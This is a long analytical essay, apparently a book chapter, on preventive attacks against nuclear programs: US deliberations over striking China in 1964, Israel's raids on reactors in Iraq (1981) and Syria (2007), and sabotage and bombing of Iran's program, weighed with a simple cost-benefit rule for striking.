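In Powell's terms, Johnson estimated that Δ, the shift in relative power, was close to zero. He worried more about the political effects, because neighboring governments might overestimate China's new strength and loosen their ties to Washington. But the United States could counter this by reassuring its allies and keeping enough conventional forces in Asia, and it was already doing most of that.

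In April 1964 he turned to the attack itself, in the State Department's *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (1964). He compared four methods:

- An American air attack would need too many sorties to destroy the targets completely.
- The Nationalists lacked the means for an air attack of their own, and the United States could not convincingly hide its help.
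- A ground attack by agents inside China was impossible because there were no such agents.
- A team of 100 Nationalist saboteurs, dropped by air, could do great damage to a plant but not destroy it.

Johnson saw a real benefit in keeping China from having a bomb. India would lose its most immediate reason for building one, and Japan might be less tempted to follow. But he had to assume that American intelligence had missed some sites. Even a good attack would delay China's program by only about four or five years, and by then China would probably have rebuilt underground, behind better air defenses. It might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson expected Chinese propagandists to present the raid, quite effectively, as an attempt to keep non-white countries militarily inferior forever. He also asked how people would react to a "half-finished U.S. effort" if China then went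 on producing bombs.

He concluded that a Chinese nuclear capability did not justify actions with "great political costs or high military risks", except in response to major Chinese aggression. He thought a covert raid was the most feasible option if the United States could deny involvement.

These points correspond closely to the terms in the simple rule for striking. Nobody doubted that China was building a bomb, so b was about 1. A strike might have greatly lowered China's chance of success within five years, but it would hardly have lowered its chance within twenty. Johnson also rated L, the loss from a Chinese bomb, as modest and C as high. A reader who rejected one of these judgments could still have accepted his conclusion because of the others.

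Bundy complained that a paper summarizing Johnson's views "defused the issue too much". In December 1964 George Rathjens, an arms-control official, restated the case for striking in *Destruction of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*. He argued that the United States had more to lose than China from the destruction of its two or three largest cities, and that Johnson had undervalued the warning a strike would give to other would-be nuclear states. The first objection is a good one, because a president who could lose Los Angeles may not be comforted by knowing that China would suffer greater destruction overall. But China had no means of destroying Los Angeles in 1964, and Johnson estimated that a strike would delay that capability by only a few years.

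### The decision of September 1964

President Johnson was less outspoken than Kennedy about China's bomb, but it still concerned him. He told a journalist that he could not let Barry Goldwater, his hawkish opponent in the coming election, and "Red China" both get the bomb at the same time.

On 15 September Rusk, Bundy, McCone and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara met over lunch at the State Department. They decided they would rather let the Chinese test than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and would consider attacking the nuclear plants only if fighting broke out with China for other reasons. They also wanted to ask the Soviets again about a joint warning, or even joint preventive action. McCone argued for another U-2 flight over the test site, as he recorded in his *Memorandum for the Record* (1964). President Johnson approved all of this the same day.

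Bundy met with Dobrynin ten days later. The ambassador treated the Chinese bomb as a settled matter and said it had no importance against either the Soviet Union or the United States. On 16 October China exploded its first device at Lop Nur, in the western desert.

Robert Johnson's April study reached the senior officials involved, and Rusk sent the president a short summary of Johnson's thinking, but Burr and Richelson could not establish whether the president ever saw the study itself. This evidence is too thin to credit Robert Johnson with the outcome, as the Diplomat's title does. The president also had other reasons to avoid a strike, since he was campaigning as the candidate of peace and wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. He did authorize the approach to Dobrynin, which suggests that he had not ruled out preventive action and objected mainly to acting alone.

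Bundy's position is uncertain too. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* quotes his note "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike and takes it as support for bombing. Burr and Richelson think he may only have wanted more analysis. In any case, he joined the others in September.

The United States also accepted China's bomb only conditionally. In November McNamara told the Joint Chiefs that China's nuclear capability was a greater long-term threat than North Vietnam and would be worth attacking if the United States began bombing North Vietnam heavily. President Johnson escalated the war in 1965 but deliberately avoided targets that could bring China into it.

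### The wrong bomb

American analysts had expected China to test a plutonium bomb. The existing nuclear powers had all used plutonium in their first tests, and a simple bomb needs less plutonium than highly enriched uranium. In March 1963 a U-2 photographed a heavily guarded plant at Baotou that resembled a French plutonium reactor, and the analysts concluded that it was one. *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963), an intelligence estimate since published by the State Department, acknowledged that "the gaps in our information remain substantial".

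They also knew about the real source, a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. The plant used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push uranium gas through porous barriers many times because each pass raises the share of U-235 only slightly. American officials calculated that the building could hold about 1,800 stages, while weapons-grade uranium required about 4,000. Nationalist intelligence believed that Lanzhou was already running in 1963, but nobody in Washington seems to have taken the report seriously. By mid-January 1964 the plant had made its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium. Robert Johnson, relying on the official estimates, still described it as "incomplete and possibly incompleteable".

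The mistake about plutonium led analysts to expect the test too late. In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a tower at Lop Nur, and the analysts judged that the site could be ready in two months. Yet they predicted that China would not test before the end of the year, because Baotou could not have produced enough plutonium. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, thought it unlikely that the Chinese would build a tower without a bomb to put on it. He had also read a report that Premier Zhou Enlai had told Mali's leader to expect a test in October. Two outside nuclear advisers warned the CIA that it was wrong to assume the bomb would use plutonium. On 15 October the agency's scientists accepted that China could test at any time, but said they expected a test within six to eight months. China tested the next day. Air Force planes collected debris from the cloud, and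 the Atomic Energy Commission found U-235 in it.

The table compares what American analysts believed about the main sites with what Burr and Richelson report about them.

| Site | American belief, 1963–64 | Actual role |
|---|---|---|
| Baotou | Plutonium reactor, probable source of the first bomb | Fuel plant that made a uranium compound used in enrichment |
| Lanzhou | Unfinished enrichment plant, too small for weapons | Source of the first bomb's uranium |
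| Jiuquan | Site of a plutonium reactor, spotted only in 1964 | Made the first bomb's nuclear parts; reactor still years from running |
| "Code 601", near Beijing | Research institute | Made uranium gas for Lanzhou |

Sabotaging only Baotou, the target that most interested the planners, might therefore have slowed later production, but it would not have delayed the first bomb. A heavy air attack on all known sites in 1963 would probably have included Lanzhou. The Americans did not know how much the program depended on that plant, but destroying it might have delayed the program by years.

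By the time President Johnson decided, this chance had mostly passed. Workers at Jiuquan had produced the first nuclear components in April and assembled a test device on 19 August. The risk of a half-finished effort, which Johnson had warned about, was therefore greater than he knew. An attack in September could have stopped China from making many more bombs for a while, but unless it happened to destroy that device, China could still have tested it, perhaps within weeks.

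The analysts correctly judged that China was building a bomb (b), but they were wrong about which facility mattered and how much time was left. Any estimate they gave the president of the chance of a Chinese bomb after a strike (q1) would therefore have been close to a guess.

### Moscow reconsiders in 1969

Five years later the two superpowers had reversed roles. China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and in March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River, after what most historians now regard as a Chinese ambush. Further clashes followed that summer. In August the Soviet government threatened action against China's nuclear facilities, and a Soviet embassy official in Washington asked a State Department specialist over lunch how the United States would react to an attack on those facilities.

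President Richard Nixon did not give Moscow the kind of approval for action against China that Kennedy had once sought from Moscow. According to the memoirs of Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, Nixon had already told the National Security Council that it was against American interests to let the Soviet Union smash China. In early September a senior State Department official said publicly that the United States would be deeply concerned if the Sino-Soviet quarrel became a major war. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a U.S. official, had already argued in a 1963 paper, which Burr describes, that a modest Chinese arsenal might even suit the United States because it could threaten the Soviet Union but not America. However, the journalist Patrick Tyler later argued that Nixon seriously considered giving a Soviet strike his tacit support.

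The Soviet premier met Zhou at Beijing's airport on 11 September, and border talks began in October. Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow intended to strike. The threat worked if its main purpose was to frighten China into negotiating. If Moscow did intend to strike, it had reasons besides American disapproval to hold back. China shared a border of several thousand kilometers with the Soviet Union, had nuclear weapons by then, and could have fought a long ground war. Soviet leaders had passed up a less risky opportunity in 1963 and 1964, when China did not yet have nuclear weapons and the Americans were offering to help.

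### After acceptance

China's nuclear test caused little panic outside Taiwan, where Chiang Kai-shek demanded an attack on the mainland's nuclear plants. The United States turned to export controls and closer surveillance, and renewed its promises to defend its Asian allies. A committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, considered recommending a strike as part of a wider policy against proliferation. It recommended an international treaty instead, and most governments eventually joined one. Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, and Burr and Richelson suggest that the Chinese bomb may have hastened the reconciliation between the two countries.

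The alarming forecasts did not come true. Just before the test, a Pentagon office predicted that China could destroy New York and Washington by 1975, and that by 1980 a serious conflict might kill 100 million Americans. China did not deploy missiles that could reach the whole continental United States until the early 1980s, and then only a few. Its arsenal has grown quickly in recent years, to roughly 600 warheads by 2025 according to public estimates, but a raid in 1964 that delayed the program by five years would hardly have prevented this growth.

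Accepting China's bomb did have drawbacks. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan followed. An attack on China might have delayed this spread, though India had other motives, and a rebuilt Chinese program would have revived India's fear of a Chinese bomb. In *The United States, China, and the Bomb*, Burr notes that, as far as he can tell, nobody in 1964 foresaw China's apparent later role as a supplier of nuclear weapons technology. Robert Johnson had thought carefully about how China might use its own bombs, but not about what it might give to other countries.

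Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would "undoubtedly" have done far more harm than good. They are probably right, but "undoubtedly" is too strong because no one can be sure how China would have responded. It might have accepted a raid without retaliating, as Iraq did in 1981, or it might have sent troops into Vietnam.

The good outcome is also only weak evidence that the officials judged Mao correctly. They expected caution, and China was mostly cautious toward the United States. But in 1966 Mao began the Cultural Revolution, which threw his government and parts of the nuclear program into turmoil, and in 1969 his troops fought the Soviet Union, a nuclear superpower. No American estimate from 1964 had included either possibility, and a more reckless faction could have gained control of the bombs.

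The argument that a strike would only delay China's bomb holds up better because it did not depend on Mao's character. If China had turned reckless in 1970, a strike in 1964 would at best have postponed the danger to about 1975, and the United States would then have faced hidden plants and a government it had already bombed. To keep China from the bomb permanently, President Johnson would have had to be willing to attack again every few years, and none of his advisers proposed that.

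## What did Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq and Syria achieve?

The United States held back from striking China in 1964, but Israel attacked when it faced similar decisions over Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. In each raid, Israel took minutes to wreck the one reactor its enemy was counting on for plutonium, and lost no aircraft. Nobody has confirmed any Syrian attempt to rebuild. Iraq began a large secret program to enrich uranium instead, and historians still disagree about whether Israel would have been safer if it had left the Iraqi reactor alone.

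### What the Iraqi reactor could do

Iraq signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Under this treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, inspect their declared nuclear sites. In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a type of reactor that would have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year, as Reiter recounts in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005). France refused and sold Iraq a research reactor instead. The French called it Osirak, combining "Osiris", the name of the reactor's design, with "Iraq".

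Iraq's leaders gave Israel good reason for suspicion. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, said publicly in September 1975 that buying French reactors was the first real step toward an Arab atomic weapon, whatever their declared purpose. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist who later defected, wrote that Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to break the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and build a bomb.

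Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium. The operators would have had to replace parts of the core with 15 to 20 pieces of extra uranium and surround the core with more. Reiter collects estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made. The highest comes from Jeremy Tamsett, who in 2004 wrote what Reiter considers the best defense of the raid. The last column of the table shows how long it would take to make 5 kilograms, the amount Reiter says the most compact bomb design requires.

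| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | About 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | About 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | About 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | About 8 kg | 7–8 months |
| Tamsett, 2004 | 25 kg | 2–3 months |

Tamsett's figure is hard to believe. As a rule of thumb, a reactor designed to make plutonium produces about a gram a day for each megawatt of heat. Osirak could have run at about 40 megawatts at most, and even a purpose-built reactor of that power would have made only about 12 kilograms in 300 days. The CIA thought that a full blanket of uranium around the core could have raised Osirak's output to 10 kilograms, but that Iraq would have struggled to build one unnoticed. The US Congressional Research Service was the most skeptical. Soon after the raid, it estimated that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30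 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist who used new Iraqi sources, explains Iraq's purpose differently. In her 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she writes that Iraq wanted Osirak for the know-how it would need if it later acquired a better reactor that nobody inspected. If she is right, the reactor was a less urgent target but still posed some danger.

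### Would inspectors have noticed?

All these estimates assume that Iraq could have evaded inspection. According to Reiter, making plutonium for one bomb would have required about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. The staff would have had to rearrange the core, shut down the reactor and falsify its records while French technicians worked there every day and IAEA inspectors visited every two to four weeks. Making plutonium would also have used more fuel than ordinary research, and France could have cut off the supply. Imad Khadduri, another former Iraqi nuclear scientist, called the idea of making bomb plutonium under these conditions "delusional".

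The French also took precautions with the fuel. They had agreed to supply uranium enriched to 93 percent, which Iraq could in principle have put directly into a bomb, and shipped about 12 kilograms of it in 1980. But they had developed a fuel called Caramel, enriched to only about 7 percent, and wanted to send that in future. They also told the United States about secret technical measures, such as irradiating the uranium in advance, which made it harder to handle. According to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), a reprint of an introduction by the US National Security Archive, it is unclear whether France told Israel about these measures. If it did not, Israel was judging the danger without some of the best evidence that it was limited.

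Roger Richter, who had worked for the IAEA, told Congress after Israel's raid on the Iraqi reactor that inspections would have failed. Other critics pointed out that Iraq had kept inspectors away for some months in 1980, supposedly because the site was unsafe after an Iranian air raid. Iraq could have used the war with Iran to justify blackouts that would have made cameras useless, and it had not yet formally agreed to any cameras. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed through the 1980 episode and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

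He is less convincing about the longer run. Iraq had agreed to admit French technicians only until 1989, and inspectors can report a violation but not stop it. A government willing to invade Kuwait in 1990 might also have been willing to lose its French fuel. It would then have kept any plutonium it had already made, but would still have needed to separate it from the uranium and build a working bomb.

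### The decision to strike

Before bombing Iraq's reactor, Israel asked France to stop helping with the project. In 1979, Israeli agents blew up reactor parts at a French factory shortly before delivery. They probably also killed an Egyptian engineer who worked for Iraq.

Iran bombed the site first. On 30 September 1980, eight days after Iraq invaded Iran, Iranian jets attacked Tuwaitha, the research center outside Baghdad that housed Osirak. An article by Jeffrey Fields for USC Dornsife says the CIA reported that the jets hit "only secondary buildings". Unredacted's *Document Friday when Iran bombed Iraq's nuclear reactor* (2012) adds that Iran probably shared aerial photographs with Israel, which would have helped Israel plan its own strike. Fuhrmann notes that Israel had proposed joint strikes to Iran in 1977, when the Shah was still in power.

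In the fall of 1980, Israeli military intelligence expected Osirak to start up between July and November 1981, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak*. The government believed that bombing a running reactor would spread fallout over Baghdad, so it thought it had less than a year to strike. Richard Wilson, an American physicist who inspected the ruins in 1982, disputed this, but the cabinet did not have his analysis when it made its decision.

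Menachem Begin's advisers disagreed about whether to strike the Osirak reactor. His deputy prime minister, Yigael Yadin, opposed a raid, as did the heads of military intelligence and of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Some opponents thought Osirak was not an imminent threat and preferred to wait, according to the Arms Control Association. The cabinet approved a strike in October 1980, by ten votes to six in most accounts. The association credits the decision to the force of Begin's personality.

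Israel postponed the raid more than once. In May 1981 Shimon Peres, leader of the opposition Labor Party, urged Begin to call it off. François Mitterrand had just won the French presidency, and he was friendlier to Israel and stricter about nuclear exports than his predecessors. Waiting a few months might have shown whether he would solve the problem without bombs. But Begin faced an election on 30 June and doubted that Peres would ever order the attack. He thought Israel could lose its chance if the reactor started up or if he lost office. Many people suspected that he also wanted to impress voters, and his party won the election.

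### The raid and the response

On 7 June eight F-16s, escorted by F-15s, crossed Jordanian and Saudi airspace and bombed Osirak for less than two minutes. They destroyed the main reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. The bombs did not damage the 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that France had already delivered.

Begin telephoned the American ambassador, Samuel Lewis, with the news that evening. The attack surprised President Ronald Reagan's administration, even though Lewis had warned the previous president, Jimmy Carter, in July 1980 that Begin might strike. The warning apparently did not reach Reagan's team. The Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak* blames a breakdown in communication between the White House and the intelligence agencies.

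American law allowed Israel to use its American jets only in legitimate self-defense. The administration therefore suspended deliveries of more F-16s while it considered whether Israel had broken this condition. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted to punish Israel. A British official overheard him say that Begin "must have lost control of his senses", according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Israel's raid on Osirak*.

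Other officials wanted a milder response. Tanter (1981), in *Israel's Air Strike on Iraq's Nuclear Facility*, a memorandum for the National Security Council, recommended a "middle course" that would distance the United States from the raid without severely punishing Israel. The Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* (2021) describes Secretary of State Alexander Haig's proposal to condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment". Reagan approved this strategy on 12 June, according to the UMD Digital Archive's *The Osirak Air Raid*. His national security adviser, Richard Allen, told him he could treat the matter as political and did not have to decide whether Israel had violated the law. Deliveries resumed within a few months.

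On 19 June, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The council also said that Iraq deserved compensation and called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to the IAEA. But it imposed no sanctions, and Israel did not comply. The IAEA suspended technical aid to Israel. When IAEA members rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials in 1982, the American delegates walked out, and the United States stopped taking part in the agency until February 1983.

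C in the simple rule for striking turned out to be low. Iraq was fighting Iran and could hardly open a second front. Libya wanted to bomb Israel's reactor at Dimona in retaliation, but Fuhrmann reports that neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union was interested in helping. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona ten years later, during the 1991 Gulf War, and missed. Saddam thought the raid had helped him by winning Iraq international sympathy.

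### Did the raid delay an Iraqi bomb?

Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it fought the American-led coalition in 1991. The Los Angeles Times' *'81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial* reports that Israeli specialists said in September 1990 that, without the raid, Iraq would already have made enough plutonium for bombs. The former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak claimed in 2002 that the raid had delayed the program by as much as 15 years. The Israeli strategist Shai Feldman argued in "The Bombing of Osiraq—Revisited" (1982) that inspections were not a dependable safeguard. Tamsett adds that losing Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enrichment, which proved too difficult to master in time.

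The critics point to the secret nuclear program that Iraq began after the raid. Saddam had imprisoned Jafar Dhia Jafar, the country's leading nuclear physicist, in 1979. After the raid he brought Jafar back and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because leaving would have revealed Iraq's intentions. IAEA inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins, while Iraqi engineers worked elsewhere. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught Iraq to hide the heat from its factories and to fit them with walls that would blow out in an explosion and leave the rest of the building standing.

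US State Department analysts judged early on that Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor had set Iraq back but might have done more harm than good, and they predicted that Iraq would try to evade inspectors for years, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021). Charles Duelfer's 2004 report for the CIA, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), links the loss of the reactor to Iraq's secret enrichment program.

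By the most quoted figures, which Reiter cites, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. He takes them from a 2003 television interview with Hamza and from Jafar's memoir. Neither is an audited account, and Reiter does not state which years the figures cover or whether the dollar amounts are annual. Elsewhere he describes the growth as roughly fifteenfold, although his numbers imply 17 times the staff and 25 times the money. The figures are good evidence that the program became much larger, but not of how much larger.

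Hamza is a particularly weak witness. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who had defected, called him a "professional liar". David Albright, a former weapons inspector who had written an article with Hamza, came to think Hamza exaggerated. Hamza has also supported both sides. He claimed Iraq would have had a bomb by 1990 without the raid, but he also called the raid a mistake and conceded that it was difficult to cheat with Osirak.

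Even if the figures are right, the raid may not have caused all the growth. Iraq was at war with a larger neighbor, and Saddam might have expanded a weapons program anyway. How much this matters depends largely on what existed before June 1981. Reiter accepts that Iraq already had a weapons program and thinks the raid made Saddam more committed to it. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, goes further and concludes that the attack "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". Fields quotes her description of the earlier effort as "directionless and disorganized". Saddam's reported order of December 1979 fits poorly with her view, but the report comes from Hamza. Even if Saddam did order a bomb, the order was only a small part of a program if nobody organized the work.

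Enrichment was slow. Iraq tried several methods, and by August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000, which Jafar thought would be ready in 1993 or 1994. Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995 and for three more a year by 1997. After it invaded Kuwait, Iraq also began a crash effort to make one bomb from the uranium it already had, including the 12 kilograms from France. The Israeli specialists praised the raid in September 1990, shortly after this effort began. Braut-Hegghammer warns in her policy brief that a strike can create a false sense of security.

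Each side needs its own account of an Iraq that Israel did not bomb:

- For the raid to have prevented a bomb by 1991, Iraq would have had to run Osirak for years, hide its plutonium from the French or throw them out, separate the plutonium and design a working weapon.
- For the raid to have made a bomb more likely, Iraq would have had to stay fairly unfocused without it, or at least start enriching uranium later and with less money.

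The first account has too many steps to be very likely. Reiter points out that in 1991 Iraqi scientists still had not solved several problems of bomb design, including the explosive lenses that compress the core. They would have faced the same problems with plutonium, and a smaller team would be unlikely to have solved them sooner. The second account is more plausible, but it assumes that Saddam would have been patient. He wanted a bomb, had plenty of oil money before the war with Iran and might have tired of a reactor he could not use. Reiter concedes that successful inspections might eventually have driven him to a secret program, but thinks it would probably have started later.

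Both sides could be partly right if they measure different periods. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the raid lowered Iraq's chance of having a bomb by 1991 from 10 to 3 percent but raised its chance of having one by 2000 from 30 to 50 percent. The raid would then look like a success in 1991 and a serious mistake by 2000. Braut-Hegghammer similarly concludes that the raid had "mixed effects", because Iraq became more determined but had to take a harder route.

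The Gulf War then ended the program. After its defeat in 1991, Iraq had to accept intrusive UN inspections, and the inspectors found and dismantled what the bombers had missed. Kenneth Pollack, a former National Security Council official, argued that the 1981 raid delayed Saddam just long enough for this to happen. But Begin could not have counted on Saddam to invade Kuwait in 1990 and provoke a war with the United States. If Saddam had waited until 1996, he might have had several bombs. The raid probably gave Israel little extra time and left it facing a more dangerous program, which a later war happened to stop. That is less than the success American and Israeli leaders have often claimed. In *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme*, Messmer (2024) treats the raid as a warning about miscalculation.

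### Finding the reactor at al-Kibar

Syria secretly built its reactor at al-Kibar, in the desert near the Euphrates, with North Korean help. American analysts had seen a large building there in satellite images but could not tell what it was, because the Syrians had hidden its shape behind extra walls and a false roof. According to David Makovsky's 2012 *New Yorker* article "The Silent Strike", Mossad agents broke into the Vienna apartment of Syria's atomic energy chief in March 2007 and copied the files on his computer. They found about three dozen photographs taken inside the building, showing a reactor much like the one at Yongbyon that had made the plutonium for North Korea's bombs.

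The head of the Mossad took the evidence to Washington in April. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert hoped the United States would destroy the reactor, and later asked President George W. Bush to do it.

American intelligence officials said at a press briefing in April 2008 that they had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a nuclear weapons program. Their confidence in a weapons program was low because they had found no plant to separate plutonium from the reactor's fuel and no sign of work on a warhead. They still believed that the reactor was for weapons, since it was unsuited to research and had no power lines.

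Bush refused to bomb the Syrian reactor. In his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), he recalled telling Olmert that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies told him it had a weapons program. He had gone to war in Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist, which must have made him more careful about evidence. Fuhrmann quotes him as saying that the Air Force could easily have destroyed the target, but that bombing without warning or an announced justification "would create severe blowback". Bush considered a covert raid too risky. He preferred to expose the reactor and demand that Syria dismantle it under IAEA supervision, with the threat of force in reserve. Vice President Dick Cheney argued for an American strike, but by Cheney's own account, no other adviser supported him when Bush asked.

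Olmert told Bush that this plan disturbed him. Israeli leaders expected President Bashar al-Assad to stall until the reactor was running, when an attack could have released radioactive material into the Euphrates. They had seen essentially the same evidence as Bush, but a Syrian bomb would have threatened Israel's existence, so L was far higher for Olmert. Bush also had well over 100,000 soldiers in neighboring Iraq, where Syria could have made their war harder. The two governments could therefore agree about b, the probability of a weapons program, and still reach opposite decisions.

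Soon after midnight on 6 September 2007, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the building. CIA director Michael Hayden later said the reactor could have made enough plutonium for one or two bombs within a year of starting. This fits the rule of thumb above, by which a reactor the size of Yongbyon's, producing about 25 megawatts of heat, would make roughly 7 kilograms of plutonium a year.

### Silence as protection against retaliation

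Begin had announced the Osirak raid and defended it at length, but Olmert's government did not comment on the strike in Syria, and Israeli censors stopped local journalists from reporting what they knew. According to Bush's memoir, Olmert asked him to keep the operation secret too, because he did not want Assad to feel forced to retaliate. Israeli officials reasoned that Assad might accept the loss if he could deny that it had happened.

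Assad denied that Israel had hit a reactor. Syria's news agency reported that air defenses had driven off Israeli planes, which had dropped some munitions without doing damage. A few weeks later Assad told the BBC that Israel had hit an unused military building. His forces did not retaliate. In May 2008 Israel and Syria announced that they were holding indirect peace talks through Turkey, which would have been difficult if Assad had been publicly humiliated.

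It is hard to tell how much Israel's silence contributed to Syria's restraint. Syria's air force was no match for Israel's, and Assad had his own reason to keep quiet, since complaining about the strike would have meant admitting that he had secretly built a reactor. Saddam had no such reason in 1981, because Osirak was already public knowledge. Still, silence had little downside for Olmert and gave Assad a way to back down, which he took. It would work less well if many people could see the target burning or if the attacked government wanted a reason to fight.

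The secrecy also made it harder to establish what Israel had bombed. Syria bulldozed the remains and put up a new building on the site before the IAEA received the American photographs. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, criticized Israel for attacking and the United States for not sharing its information sooner. When his inspectors were able to visit in June 2008, they found particles of processed uranium. Syria claimed these came from Israeli bombs, which the IAEA thought unlikely.

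In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its governing board reported Syria to the Security Council the following month, but the council took no action. In September 2025 the IAEA reported that samples it had taken the year before at another Syrian site also contained processed uranium.

In March 2018, Israel acknowledged its 2007 strike on Syria's reactor. By then Assad had been fighting a civil war for seven years and was much less likely to retaliate. Israel's intelligence minister presented the raid as a message to Iran, which Israel could not do while it was keeping the strike secret.

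### Two favorable cases

The two raids shared several advantages. Each target was a chokepoint in a nuclear program, and neither reactor was running yet, so there was no danger of fallout. Neither state had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and both had bought technology they could not easily make themselves. France considered rebuilding Osirak, and Saudi Arabia offered to help pay, but France eventually declined.

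The outcomes still differed, and the differences between the targets may explain why.

| | Osirak | Al-Kibar |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | France | North Korea |
| Inspection before the raid | French technicians and the IAEA | None |
| Suitability for making plutonium | Poor | Good |
| Israel's public position | Claimed the raid immediately | Silent until 2018 |
| Later weapons effort | Large secret enrichment program | None confirmed |

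The strike on Syria looks better than the one on Iraq in almost every respect. Al-Kibar could have made plutonium steadily without being monitored, so destroying it removed a more serious threat. Israel also lost less visibility by attacking. Before the 1981 strike, Iraq's main nuclear project was in a building where many foreigners worked, and afterward it was at sites the IAEA did not know about. Syria had already hidden its reactor, so the strike could not turn an open program into a secret one.

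Syria's more limited resources may also have mattered. Braut-Hegghammer suggests in her policy brief that a state with little nuclear infrastructure may decide after an attack that rebuilding would cost too much, while one with more advanced technology may become more determined. Iraq had oil money, several hundred nuclear scientists and a second route to a bomb. Syria had far less money and relied heavily on North Korea, whose help had become public.

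But no one can know what would have happened in Syria without the strike, either. The civil war that broke out in 2011, less than four years after the strike, might have halted the program anyway, but it might also have made the reactor more dangerous. The Islamic State, a jihadist group, held the area around al-Kibar from 2014 to 2017, and supporters of the strike often point out that the group could have captured the reactor and its plutonium. It would have struggled to make a bomb, but it could have spread radioactive material or threatened to.

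Future attackers are unlikely to find conditions as good as these. Reiter lists Iraq, Iran and North Korea among the states that responded to the Osirak raid by dispersing and hiding their nuclear facilities. Syria, which put everything into one building, was an exception.

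## What have sabotage and bombing done to Iran's nuclear program?

After the Osirak raid, Iran spread its nuclear work over many sites and put one enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Its opponents, mainly Israel and the United States, have since used malware, assassination, explosives and, from June 2025, two bombing campaigns. By early December 2026, these attacks had destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running, and nobody had published evidence that Iran was building a weapon. But the IAEA had not checked Iran's highly enriched uranium for almost eighteen months, and Iran had enough of it for about ten bombs if enriched further.

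### Stuxnet and the killing of scientists

Stuxnet was a computer worm that attacked the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's largest enrichment plant. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. The worm spread through Windows computers until it reached the controllers that set the centrifuges' speed. It then sped the rotors up from the usual 1,064 turns a second to about 1,410, or slowed them almost to a stop. These changes, which the worm hid from the operators, can stress a rotor enough to break it apart.

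David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security estimated at the end of 2010 that the worm might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that officials in President Barack Obama's administration believed it had delayed Iran's program by 18 months to two years, but that other experts doubted this. Ivanka Barzashka, one of the doubters, used IAEA figures in "Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?" (2013) to show that Iran's enrichment capacity grew during the attacks. She suggested that the worm may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses.

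Rising output does not rule out a delay, since it might have risen faster without the worm. But the officials who gave the longer estimate worked for a government that had probably ordered the attack, and outsiders could not check their figure.

Between January 2010 and January 2012 assassins killed four scientists with links to the nuclear program. They wounded a fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi, who became head of Iran's atomic energy organization less than three months later. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier work on a warhead. Iran blamed Israel for the killings. There are few estimates of how long the killings delayed the program, and most don't separate them from other kinds of sabotage. When Meir Dagan retired as head of the Mossad in January 2011, he said that technical difficulties could keep Iran from a bomb until about 2015. Iran had no bomb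 in 2015, but American intelligence agencies and the IAEA think it had stopped developing a warhead in 2003. If they are right, nobody can tell how much of the delay sabotage caused.

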